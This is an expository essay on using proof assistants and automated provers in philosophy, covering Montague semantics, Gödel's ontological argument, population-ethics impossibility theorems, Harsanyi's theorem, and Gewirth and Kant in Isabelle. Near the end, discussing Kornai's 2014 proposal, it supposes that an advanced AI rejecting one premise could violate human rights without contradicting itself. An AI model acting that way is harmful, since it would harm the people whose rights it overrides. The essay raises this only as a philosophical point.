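Distinctions between claims that are true in exactly the same worlds are called hyperintensional, and they are common outside philosophy too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hyperintensionality, people are more likely to expect a good outcome when told they have a 40 per cent chance of success than when told they have a 60 per cent chance of failure.

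Carnap, and later David Lewis, addressed this problem by including the meanings of a sentence's parts in its own meaning. "Green grass is green" and "white snow is white" then differ in meaning, because only the first includes the meaning of "grass". But "woodchuck" and "groundhog" name the same animal, so this remedy gives "Phil is a woodchuck" and "Phil is a groundhog" the same meaning, even though someone can believe the second without believing the first.

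Meanings with too much structure also lead to a paradox that Russell described in 1903. For every set S of propositions, there is the proposition that all members of S are true. If propositions have parts, as sentences do, different sets give different propositions. Let R be the set of all such propositions that do not belong to the set they are about. Then the proposition that all members of R are true belongs to R if and only if it does not. So this remedy needs restrictions, as set theory did after Frege.

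Other philosophers add impossible worlds, such as one where Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Any two sentences can then have different meanings, but someone has to decide which impossible worlds to allow. If every set of sentences has a world where exactly those sentences are true, "it is cold and wet" no longer entails "it is cold", because in some worlds the first is true and the second is false.

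Berto (2024), in *Hyperintensionality and overfitting*, proposes a simpler addition, which is to treat a proposition as a set of worlds together with a topic, meaning what the proposition is about. Gettier's conclusion is about knowledge and "2 + 2 = 4" is about numbers, so they are different propositions. But in such theories, words like "or" and "not" usually add nothing to the topic. "Justified true belief either can or cannot fall short of knowledge" is then also a necessary truth with the same topic as Gettier's conclusion. The theory therefore still treats these two as the same proposition, though before 1963 everyone accepted the "either can or cannot" sentence and hardly anyone accepted Gettier's conclusion.

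Timothy Williamson thinks philosophers should resist such additions. As Kit Fine summarizes his view in *Comments on Timothy Williamson’s ‘Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy’*, the judgments behind them come from mental shortcuts that sometimes mislead us, so a theory with enough adjustable parts to fit those judgments is fitting errors, like a statistician who draws a curve through every stray measurement. Fine's own theory identifies the meaning of a sentence with the states that make it true and the states that make it false. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson objects that this lets a sentence and its negation vary too independently. Fine and Williamson (2026) continued the argument in a public debate in Oxford in March.

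Williamson may be right about facts, and a glass's containing water could well be the same fact as its containing H₂O. But someone who checks a translation needs to know more than whether two sentences are true in the same possible worlds, because a proof of one necessary truth usually doesn't prove another. In practice, people compare the formulas themselves, which differ as finely as sentences do, and judge which differences matter.

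### The Formal Atlas

*Formalizing Formal Semantics* (Chatzikyriakidis and Talman, November 2026) describes the Formal Atlas, a collection of theories of meaning written for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Its main case is PTQ, with all seventeen of Montague's grammar rules and the translation rule that matches each. Rocq has checked 443 statements about PTQ and 225 about a 1975 book by Daniel Gallin, who showed how to rewrite Montague's logic with explicit variables for worlds and times.

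One result proves that "ninety rises" doesn't follow in Montague's theory. The proof uses a countermodel with one world and two moments. The temperature has one value at the first moment and another at the second, while ninety has the first value at both moments. The proof translates the English sentences by Montague's rules and shows that the premises are true in the model and the conclusion is false. It also shows that the model obeys all nine families of postulates in the formal version, since otherwise it might not be a model that Montague allowed.

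The first version of this work had two of Montague's clauses wrong. One gave verb phrases an extra layer of intension. The other defined "necessarily" as "true in all worlds at the present time", though Montague meant all worlds and all times. With the wrong definition, "necessarily, it is noon" would be true every day at noon. Rocq accepted the proofs because they followed from the definitions as written. Somebody found the mistakes only by comparing the definitions with Montague's paper.

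Montague's grammar was a favourable case for getting a formalization right, because he had written his theory in mathematical notation, the paper is short, and specialists have studied it for fifty years. Someone who formalizes an argument about fairness has no such text to check the formalization against.

The work also uncovered errors in published theories. Montague's literal rules cannot produce two of the example sentences he printed. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof's 1991 paper on dynamic logic contains laws that have counterexamples, including the law that "A or A" is equivalent to A. In their logic, "a man came in" introduces a man whom later pronouns can refer to, so one can continue with "he sat down". "A man came in or a man came in" is true in the same cases but introduces nobody for later pronouns to refer to. The law holds for sentences that introduce nobody new, and Chatzikyriakidis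 and Talman proved that version.

Another part of the Atlas deals with what speakers suggest beyond the literal meaning of their words. Suppose there are two biscuits and Ben says he ate some of them. This is literally true whether he ate one or both, but if he had eaten both, he could have said the more informative "all". In a simple model of how speakers choose their words, someone who ate both says "some" a third of the time, and someone who ate one always does. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, a hearer should therefore give a probability of 3/4 to one biscuit and 1/4 to both. Rocq can verify such numbers exactly, but it can't check whether people reason this way.

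Language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, helped throughout with definitions, searches, proofs and repairs. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman did not measure how much time this saved, but they think a single developer would have struggled to build the Atlas without the models' help. They also insist that people other than the developers still need to compare the formal versions with their sources, even where every proof has passed. The Atlas has an experimental feature that turns a user's claim into a formal statement and tries to prove it. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman warn that a successful proof doesn't show that the statement expresses the claim.

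Linglib (2026), a similar library for Lean, adds a check against data. Its files record observations about language, for example that adults usually take "some" to mean "not all", and contributors prove that a theory predicts them. If somebody changes the definition of "every", Lean reports which of these proofs no longer work. The Linglib page describes the library as an experiment in "AI for Linguistics" and includes a request for readers to report inaccuracies.

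A proof assistant can catch some errors of meaning without any data. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) reports that partially formalizing an earlier system exposed dictionary entries whose meanings had the wrong type for their part of speech, as if a noun had the meaning of a whole sentence. But the faulty definition of "necessarily" had the right type, so type checking would have missed it.

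### Fluency without a theory

Language models learned to write fluent English by predicting text, without being given Montague's rules. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that this refutes Chomsky's approach to language, because the models learn grammar from examples without the inborn principles that Chomsky thought necessary. The linguists Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied the same year that the models need far more text than any child hears, and that a system can produce language without explaining it.

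That dispute is mostly about grammar. On meaning, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. When one of the people meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus does not know what to answer, because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and concepts, which a system can learn from text.

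Current models give sensible answers to requests like the one about the bear, which counts against what the octopus argument predicted. This is an imperfect test, because many of these models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers. Still, their success is strong evidence that a machine can use English well without an explicit theory of meaning.

The fluency of language models is much weaker evidence against Montague's claim that such a theory is possible. People were fluent long before anyone wrote down a rule of grammar, and Montague regarded the study of meaning as mathematics, not psychology. His theory was meant to determine what follows from a sentence, whoever or whatever produces it. A fluent model can translate "every man loves a woman" into logic in a second, but someone checking the translation still has to know that the sentence has two readings and which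 one the argument depends on.

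## Gödel's ontological argument in a theorem prover

Like Montague, Kurt Gödel left a text already in logical notation, in his case a proof that God exists. He worked on the proof for decades, and in 1970 he asked the logician Dana Scott to look after some notes on it in confidence. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, recount that Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar without permission, and word spread quickly. Gödel never published the proof himself. Oppy (2017), in *Gödel*, quotes the diary of the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote that Gödel feared people would think he really believed in God, when he was only carrying out a logical investigation.

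An ontological argument is an attempt to prove that God exists from definitions and axioms alone. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and argued that such a being would be greater if it existed in reality. Leibniz objected that such arguments rest on an unproved assumption that God is possible. Gödel tried to prove both that God is possible and that God exists.

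### The argument in Scott's version

The only undefined word is "positive", which applies to properties and is written P. The symbol □ means "necessarily", or "in every possible world".

| | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | P(¬φ) ↔ ¬P(φ) | Of each property and its negation, exactly one is positive |
| Axiom 2 | P(φ) ∧ □∀x(φx → ψx) → P(ψ) | Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive |
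| Definition 1 | Gx ↔ ∀φ(P(φ) → φx) | A God-like being has every positive property |
| Axiom 3 | P(G) | Being God-like is positive |
| Axiom 4 | P(φ) → □P(φ) | Positive properties are necessarily positive |
| Definition 2 | φ ess x ↔ φx ∧ ∀ψ(ψx → □∀y(φy → ψy)) | An essence of x is a property that x has and that necessarily implies all of x's properties |
| Definition 3 | NE(x) ↔ ∀φ(φ ess x → □∃y φy) | x exists necessarily if, for each essence of x, there must be something that has it |
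| Axiom 5 | P(NE) | Necessary existence is positive |

The proof has four steps:

1. Every positive property is possible. If nothing could have a property φ, then φ would necessarily imply everything, including its own negation. The negation would then be positive by axiom 2, which contradicts axiom 1.
2. So it is possible that something is God-like, because being God-like is positive.
3. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Suppose such a being has some property ψ. Then ψ is positive, since otherwise its negation would be positive and the being would have that instead. By axiom 4, ψ is positive in every possible world, so anything God-like in any of them has ψ.
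4. By step 2, there is a God-like being in some possible world v. It exists necessarily, because necessary existence is positive, so something is God-like in every world that is possible relative to v. Our world is one of these, so something is God-like here. The same reasoning, started from our world, shows that something is God-like in every possible world.

### What the provers found

Automated theorem provers search for proofs by themselves, but the strongest ones for this kind of logic have no symbol for "necessarily". Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo, computer scientists in Berlin and Vienna, solved this problem by treating a sentence as the set of worlds in which it is true. "Necessarily p" then means that p is true in every world reachable from the current one.

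Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo reported in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (2014) that Scott's version is valid. The prover LEO-II proved step 1 in a tenth of a second, and step 4 in about the same time when it could use the earlier steps. No prover they tried could derive the conclusion from the axioms without the intermediate steps. Nitpick, a program that searches for models, showed that the axioms are consistent by finding a model in which they all hold and which contains one individual, who is God-like.

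They also found that the proof works in KB, a weaker modal logic than S5, in which Gödel's argument is usually set. In S5, worlds fall into groups, and each world can reach every world in its group. Some philosophers had criticized the argument for relying on S5, but step 4 needs only KB's assumption that if we can reach v, then v can reach us. Without that assumption the argument fails. Nitpick's counterexample has two worlds, and only the second contains a God-like being. The first world can reach the second, but the second can't reach the first.

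Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo went too far in calling the criticism of S5 "provably pointless". A critic who doubts the symmetry assumption in S5 still has a case against this argument, and can point to the exact step that depends on it. Objections to other parts of S5 no longer apply to the argument.

### The contradiction in Gödel's manuscript

Gödel's 1970 manuscript differs from Scott's version in two main ways. It derives axiom 3 from the principle that a conjunction of positive properties is positive. It also leaves "x has φ" out of the definition of essence, and this omission makes the axioms inconsistent:

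1. Take a property that nothing could have, such as being different from oneself. It necessarily implies every property, for the same reason that Frege's "if" makes a conditional with a false first part true.
2. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything.
3. A thing exists necessarily only if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it. Nothing ever has this one, so nothing could exist necessarily.
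4. But necessary existence is positive, and every positive property is possible.

LEO-II detected the inconsistency in 2013. In experiments published the next year, it took about seven and a half seconds, but people took much longer to understand the result. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo had to reconstruct the refutation in the proof assistant Isabelle before they could present it in a readable form (*The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, 2016).

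Scholars had known the manuscript for decades and had partly noticed the problem. Benzmüller and Scott point out that the philosopher Robert Adams had noticed in 1995 that an impossible property would be an essence of everything, and that this had unwelcome consequences, but he did not derive a contradiction. Scott had added the missing clause because it seemed natural to him, without knowing that it avoided an inconsistency. Gödel had included the clause in earlier notes. In a 2022 mailing-list thread called *Odifreddi*, Chow described the flaw and its repair as already known, and only the severity of the flaw as new. Benzmüller replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had reported the inconsistency before.

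Both descriptions are fair. Unlike Russell's paradox, this contradiction did little damage to the theory, because adding one short clause removes it. But anyone who accepted the manuscript as written could have proved any claim from it, including that God does not exist.

### Why everything becomes necessary

In 1987 the philosopher Howard Sobel published a more serious objection, that Gödel's axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true. This is called modal collapse. If it is raining in Oslo, for example, the axioms imply that it had to be raining there.

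1. The God-like being has the property of being such that it is raining in Oslo, as does everything else.
2. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so anything God-like in any possible world has this property.
3. In every possible world, something is God-like.
4. So it is raining in Oslo in every possible world.

The provers confirmed that the collapse also follows from Scott's axioms. The collapse would mean that nobody could ever have acted otherwise. It also makes the proof less interesting, because if "possibly", "actually" and "necessarily" all mean the same thing, showing that God is possible already shows that God exists. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably wanted the collapse. Most other philosophers have taken it as a sign that an axiom is false, though some blame the assumption in step 1 that every sentence gives rise to a property.

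C. Anthony Anderson avoided the collapse in 1990 by keeping only half of axiom 1. In his version, a property and its negation cannot both be positive, but neither has to be. He also redefined a God-like being as one whose necessary properties are exactly the positive ones. The property of being such that it is raining in Oslo can then be neutral, and God can have it without having it necessarily.

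Melvin Fitting's 2002 version applies "positive" to sets of things instead of to concepts. If it is raining in Oslo, the set of things such that it is raining in Oslo contains everything. God belongs to that set in every possible world, but this doesn't imply that it must rain there, because that set has the same members whether or not it rains. Benzmüller and David Fuenmayor verified in *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019) that both versions avoid the collapse, and found that the two are closely related.

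The logicians Odifreddi and Gomes argued in 2026 that the collapse is unavoidable in any theory where the positive properties form an ultrafilter and being God-like generates it. An ultrafilter here is a collection that contains exactly one of each property and its negation, and the conjunction of any two of its members. If it contains a property, it also contains every property shared by all the things that have that one. *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (Benzmüller 2026) gives a counterexample with two worlds and one individual, who is God-like in both. The positive properties in each world are the ones this individual has there. If it rains in only one of the worlds, the property of being such that it rains is positive in that world but not in the other, and the collapse does not occur.

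This model breaks axiom 4 because different properties are positive in different worlds. Benzmüller proved that, given the ultrafilter, axiom 4 and modal collapse are equivalent, so anyone who keeps the ultrafilter and rejects the collapse must accept that positivity varies between worlds. He prepared the paper with help from Anthropic's Claude, and Isabelle checked the proofs. The result refutes the general claim about ultrafilters, but few believers would want a theory in which the weather determines which properties are perfections.

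The same approach leads to much shorter arguments. *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (Benzmüller 2020) presents versions that avoid the collapse and work in very weak modal logics. One of them assumes that the positive properties form an ultrafilter in every world and that any conjunction of positive properties is positive. Being God-like is then positive, because it is the conjunction of them all. If nothing in some world were God-like, a property that nothing has would be positive there, which the ultrafilter rules out. So in every world something is God-like. The proof is valid and easy to follow, and an atheist can see exactly what to reject, because the ultrafilter assumption already implies that every positive property belongs to something that exists.

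### Does the encoding prove too much?

Benzmüller and Scott left three questions open in 2025, mainly about whether Gödel's repaired argument still works in S4, a logic without the symmetry assumption. In a July 2026 talk, Benzmüller suggested that AI systems might help. Proofs for the S4 questions followed within a day, but he did not circulate them. The proofs seemed to use properties such as "being in world w", which can be written in the computer encoding but not in the argument's modal language. A proof that uses such a property is correct about the encoding, but it may not be a proof in the logic the encoding is supposed to represent.

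Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, shows that this danger is real by giving a sentence of the modal language that can be proved in the encoding but fails in a suitable model. He then checked the 2025 study's results and found that all of them can also be proved within the modal language. A computer can carry out this test of faithfulness because both languages have exact rules. The test doesn't check whether the symbol P captures Gödel's idea of a positive property.

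He also answered yes to the three open questions, without the suspect properties. The first answers depended on a footnote in which Gödel extended his conjunction principle to "any number of summands". If that includes zero, the argument works even in the weakest modal logic, a result Benzmüller considered too easy to be convincing. He therefore required at least two different properties and proved the results again. In one version, this requirement made a God-like being provably impossible until he adjusted another definition. Scott's version, which assumes axiom 3 directly, does fail in S4.

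*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller 2026) translates the whole 2025 study into Lean. A program compared 548 statements in the two versions and found no differences. Lean's lists of the axioms behind each proof confirm that Scott's theorem needs only symmetry. Between them, six automated provers proved 227 of the study's 294 theorems within ten seconds each.

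### Anselm's argument with one premise

Philosophers have also used provers on Anselm's older argument. In 1991 Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta wrote it with three premises:

- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
- There is a conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable.
- If the conceivable thing than which nothing greater is conceivable does not exist in reality, then something greater than it is conceivable.

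"There is" does not imply existence in reality here, so the second premise does not already assume the conclusion. Oppenheimer and Zalta gave the argument to the theorem prover Prover9 and reported in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) that the last premise alone was enough to prove the conclusion.

Paweł Garbacz criticized the encoding the following year. Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017), in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*, agree that the encoding was not fully faithful. Among other things, they had used the same formula for a statement about "the F" and for the claim that there is such a thing as the F, which made the proof too easy. With a better encoding, the Prover9 proof needs all three premises. The mistake is similar to using one symbol for both threats and pestering in Anna's argument, and Prover9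 could not detect it.

The faulty proof had meanwhile led them to a different one-premise argument, which is valid. Suppose the greatest conceivable thing does not exist in reality. By the premise, something conceivable is greater than it. But nothing conceivable can be greater than the greatest conceivable thing, so it does exist in reality.

The premise is a problem because its second half can never be true. It is therefore true only if its first half is false, which means only if the greatest conceivable thing exists. Vestrucci (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and in God's Existence*, reports that Oppenheimer and Zalta themselves thought the premise needed independent support. In 2021 they reworded it to apply to anything than which nothing greater is conceivable, whether or not there is such a thing. The new wording avoids the problem, but the argument then needs the other two premises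 again.

### A paradox in the theory of abstract objects

Zalta's main project is a theory of abstract objects, which he has developed since the early 1980s. In this theory, an abstract object can "encode" properties that it does not have. Sherlock Holmes, for example, encodes being a detective but is not actually a detective. For any collection of properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly those.

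Zalta had to prevent a known paradox. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not have, and let k be the abstract object that encodes only K. If k has K, it encodes a property it lacks. That property can only be K, so k lacks K. If k lacks K, it encodes a property it lacks, so it has K. Zalta's rules therefore prohibited defining a property in terms of encoding.

In 2017 Daniel Kirchner, who was encoding the theory in Isabelle, found that the paradox could return because the rule did not cover phrases of the form "the thing that ..." inside a definition. The phrase "the thing that is x and encodes a property that x lacks" picks out x if x encodes such a property, and otherwise picks out nothing. One could therefore define a property that x has if this phrase picks something out, and that property is K, described differently. Zalta later changed the theory so that a description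 of a property can be well formed without describing any property.

This case shows what formalization can do for a philosopher better than Gödel's manuscript does. Zalta had written his theory with great care and was still working on it, and the discovery led to changes in it.

### Are there any positive properties?

None of these results shows that Gödel's axioms are true. Oppy doubts that anyone has explained "positive" well enough for us to find out whether they are. Suppose a property is positive if it is better to have it than to lack it. Being kind is then positive. Anything kind is also kind or cruel, so by axiom 2 being kind or cruel is positive too. But it is hard to see why it would be better to be kind or cruel than to be neither.

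Oppy also argues that, on most proposed explanations of "positive", a property can be positive only if something could have it. To know that necessary existence is positive, we would then already have to know that something could have it, which the argument was supposed to prove. A theist could answer that we recognize some perfections directly, as we recognize that Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's case. But people largely agree about Smith, while the relevant judgments about perfection appeal mostly to people who already believe in God.

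His other objection is a rival argument. He supposes that the universe began with a singularity that exists in every possible world, and that no world contains a god. He calls a property "original" if it is essential to the singularity. Original properties satisfy premises like those of a Gödelian argument, so the same reasoning proves that the singularity exists necessarily. A prover would accept both arguments, and the choice between them depends on which premises one already believes.

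Benzmüller and Scott make a similar point with an experiment. Gödel's axioms imply that no being has all the negative properties. But if one replaces "positive" with "negative" in the axioms, the provers find that an evil being necessarily exists. This being has exactly the same properties as Gödel's God, because the replacement changes only the label.

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo nevertheless consider their work a landmark. They think computers can now check both sides' arguments in such disputes, as Leibniz hoped, while people continue to discuss the concepts and axioms. Vestrucci also wants philosophers of religion to use provers, because the results can draw attention to problems with a premise, as happened with Anselm's argument. Oppy's objections don't conflict with this, since he accepts that arguments like Gödel's are valid and rejects them for other reasons. The provers have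 changed what a competent critic can say about symmetry, essence and modal collapse, but they have given theists and atheists little reason to change sides, because both can accept every proof and still disagree about axiom 5.

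## Population ethics: proofs that plausible principles conflict

Philosophers have proved that ethical principles the same person accepts can contradict one another. These proofs are called impossibility theorems. Some of the best-known come from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. A climate policy, for instance, may affect how many people ever live as well as how good their lives are.

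### The mere addition paradox

The British philosopher Derek Parfit published this paradox in 1984. Suppose we can put a number on how good a life is for the person living it. A life at 100 is excellent, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life below 0 is worse than no life at all. Here are three populations:

| Population | Who lives in it | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
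| A+ | 10 people at 100 and 10 at 20 | 1,200 | 60 |
| B | 20 people at 65 | 1,300 | 65 |

A+ is A with ten extra people, whose lives are worth living and who don't affect the original ten. The original ten might live on another island and never hear of them. So A+ doesn't seem worse than A. B seems better than A+, because it has higher total and average welfare and no inequality. If any two populations can be compared, it follows that B is better than A.

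Applying the same two steps to B adds 20 people at 13, then gives all 40 a welfare of about 42. After ten rounds there are 10,240 people at about 1.3. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) paraphrases Parfit's description of such a life: working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak. Parfit's repugnant conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

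A natural response is to look for a formula that gives more sensible rankings. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplied average welfare by a factor that grows more and more slowly as the population grows. The philosopher Theodore Sider ranked people from best off to worst off and gave each successive person less weight. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson subtracted a fixed "critical level" from each person's welfare before adding. Each formula has a cost:

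| Formula | An unwelcome result |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | Enough people at 1 are better than any number at 100 |
| Average welfare | If everyone is at −100, adding people at −99 is an improvement |
| Ng's | Starting from one person at 100, it can be better to add one person at −1 than two people at 1 |
| Sider's, halving the weight each time | Two people at 26 and 10 are better than two people at 20 |
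| Critical level of 5 | Adding one person at −20 is better than adding 100 people at 4 |

Sider did not endorse his own formula, because of what it implies about inequality.

### Arrhenius's sixth theorem

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that no cleverer formula will help. He considers the sixth, from *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011), the most compelling. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, found a mistake in its proof and repaired it. In the repaired version, no ranking of populations meets all of these conditions:

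- Egalitarian Dominance: if everyone in one population has the same welfare, and everyone in another population of the same size has less, the first population is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight loss for one person is acceptable if it lifts enough other people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss for one person is acceptable if it lifts enough worse-off people to the level where that person ends up.
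- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of terrible lives such that adding them is never better than adding any number of lives worth living.
- Quality: there is some number of terrible lives such that, whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

For the proof, let levels 1, 2 and 3 all be barely worth living. Start with a large crowd at level 3, plus any number of excellent lives. Each of the following changes produces a population at least as good as the one before:

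1. Make some of the crowd's lives terrible and the rest excellent. This is many uses of General Non-Extreme Priority, and it works if enough people gain.
2. Replace the terrible lives with a vast number of lives at level 1, by Weak Non-Sadism.
3. Bring all the excellent lives down to level 2 and enough of the new lives up to level 2, by many uses of Non-Elitism.
4. Put everyone at level 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is strictly better.

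The result is the original crowd plus many more people at level 3. Adding enough lives barely worth living to the crowd is therefore better than adding any number of excellent ones. General Non-Extreme Priority then allows one more trade, which makes a few of the level 3 lives terrible and many others excellent. If we count the newly excellent lives as part of the starting population, adding terrible lives and lives barely worth living to that population is better than adding any number of excellent lives, but Quality rules this out.

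Arrhenius's original version of Quality let the number of terrible lives depend on who else exists, but his proof chose a number that worked for one population and then used it for a larger one. A proof assistant would have rejected that step. The repaired version requires a single number that works whoever else exists. The two versions differ in the order of their quantifiers, as "every door has a key that opens it" differs from "one key opens every door". The repaired theorem assumes slightly more, but Thomas thinks its conclusion is hardly less repugnant.

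### Choosing what to give up

Anyone who follows the proof has a complete list of options, which is to reject one of the five conditions or one of the assumptions behind them. Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. The theorem gives no reason to drop one rather than another, and philosophers have chosen differently:

- J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg have argued for accepting the repugnant conclusion. Someone who adds up total welfare must also give up Quality. By that standard, a million people at −100 and 200 million at 1 are better than 10,000 people at 100.
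- Supporters of a critical level reject Weak Non-Sadism, since enough lives just below the level count as worse than any given number of terrible ones. The philosopher Erik Carlson has expressed doubts that such a result is unacceptable.
- Simon Knutsson disputes that a satisfactory theory must let some people's happiness make up for other people's suffering. This is a reason to reject General Non-Extreme Priority.
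- Some philosophers deny that a finite series of slight losses can lead from an excellent life to a terrible one. Arrhenius's proof needs such a series. Thomas compares one of its steps to the benefit of eating a gram of chocolate, so it is hard to see which step would fail to be slight.
- Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that "better than" is not transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Arrhenius replies that one can restate the theorems in terms of what people ought to choose. Instead of a contradiction, one then gets a situation in which every available choice is wrong.

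One could also say that some pairs of populations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 assumed that there are no such pairs, but his sixth theorem doesn't. Someone who accepts incomparability can still weaken its conditions from "at least as good as" to "not worse than". The steps of the proof then can't be chained together, because "not worse than" isn't transitive if some populations are incomparable.

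Philosophers may have worried too much about the repugnant conclusion. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), a joint statement by 29 researchers including Ng, Tännsjö and John Broome, says that a theory does not have to avoid the conclusion to be adequate. The signatories disagree about whether the conclusion is true. Some accept it, some are unsure, and some think it makes no sense. Their joint statement is evidence that specialists no longer treat the intuition against the conclusion as decisive, though people who disagreed had no reason to sign. The statement does not affect the sixth theorem, because the theorem's Quality condition allows the repugnant conclusion and excludes only something worse.

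Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that every candidate ranking implies some version of the repugnant conclusion, which is another reason not to judge theories by this test. Even ranking by average welfare, which is supposed to avoid the conclusion, implies a version of it when a vast number of people already live at −10. Adding a hundred people at 100 hardly changes the average, while adding enough people at 1 brings it close to 1, so the second addition ranks higher. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions without Dropping Standard* (2025) suggests that this version may not be repugnant, because the intuition against Parfit's original example doesn't clearly carry over to it.

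### Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities

Some proofs in ethics support a theory instead of showing a conflict. The economist John Harsanyi published the most influential one in 1955. It has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between gambles obey the standard rules of expected utility. We can then assign each outcome a number, called a utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.
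- Society's preferences obey the same rules.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society, and if everyone prefers one, so does society.

Harsanyi concluded that the utility of an outcome for society is a weighted sum of its utilities for individuals. If society also treats people alike, the weights are equal.

Suppose one outcome gives Ann a utility of 10 and Bob 0, another gives Ann 0 and Bob 10, and a third gives them 5 each. A coin toss between the first two gives each of them 5 on average, so both are indifferent between the toss and the third outcome, and society must be too. Its utility for the equal outcome is therefore the average of its utilities for the unequal ones, with nothing added for equality. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but later authors have published several proofs of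 the result.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to reading the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total welfare. The utilities in the theorem represent preferences between gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose Ann and Bob are cautious about gambles, and each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. If Ann has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 0, their utilities add up to 10. If they have 50 each, the sum is about 14. Adding utilities therefore ranks the equal distribution higher, although total welfare is the same in both cases.

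A utilitarian could reply that welfare is whatever a rational person's choices between gambles reveal. That explication of welfare would need its own argument, because the theorem does not provide one. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes the discussion of the theorem's ethical meaning as enormous.

Peter Diamond attacked the second assumption in 1967. If only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it directly to one of them, but under Harsanyi's assumptions an impartial society must be indifferent between the two options. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of people, so it doesn't determine whether adding someone makes the world better.

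### Gewirth and Kant in Isabelle

The methods that philosophers used on Gödel's argument can also handle a whole ethical theory. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept, on pain of contradiction, that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. In outline:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
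3. So I must regard my own freedom and well-being as good.
4. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere.
5. The same reasoning is open to every agent, so every agent has this right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded the argument in Isabelle, which can check the whole proof in under a second. They first had to decide what Gewirth meant by calling his conclusion necessary. They used a notion weaker than truth in every possible world, on which a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone says it, as "I am here now" is. They also replaced "ought implies can" with "ought implies ought to be able to", which they consider closer to Gewirth's text.

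The proof needed premises that Gewirth had not stated. One was that if an agent must regard something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to come about. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes the issues the provers uncovered as minor, but this premise matters to a critic who thinks Gewirth moves too quickly from what I need to what others owe me, because it introduces the "ought". In 2014 András Kornai proposed using Gewirth's principle to make an advanced AI respect human rights, arguing that it would otherwise contradict itself. But an AI that rejected the premise could violate those rights without contradicting itself.

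In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) used Isabelle to formalize Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles ("maxims") that one could will everyone to follow. Singh represents a maxim as circumstances, an act and a goal, such as "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money".

Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when everyone adopts a bad maxim. Singh follows Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a maxim is wrong if it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone adopted it. On another reading, the act itself becomes impossible, as promising would if nobody accepted promises any more. Singh does not use that reading because killing remains possible however many people do it.

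Isabelle then proves that lying is wrong, assuming that a lie works only if somebody believes it and that nobody believes a statement if everyone lies about it. Joking is permissible because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. Singh also discovered that Kant's rule leads to a contradiction if it applies to empty maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast, to eat breakfast". The formal version excludes such maxims, a restriction Singh had not found in the literature on Kant.

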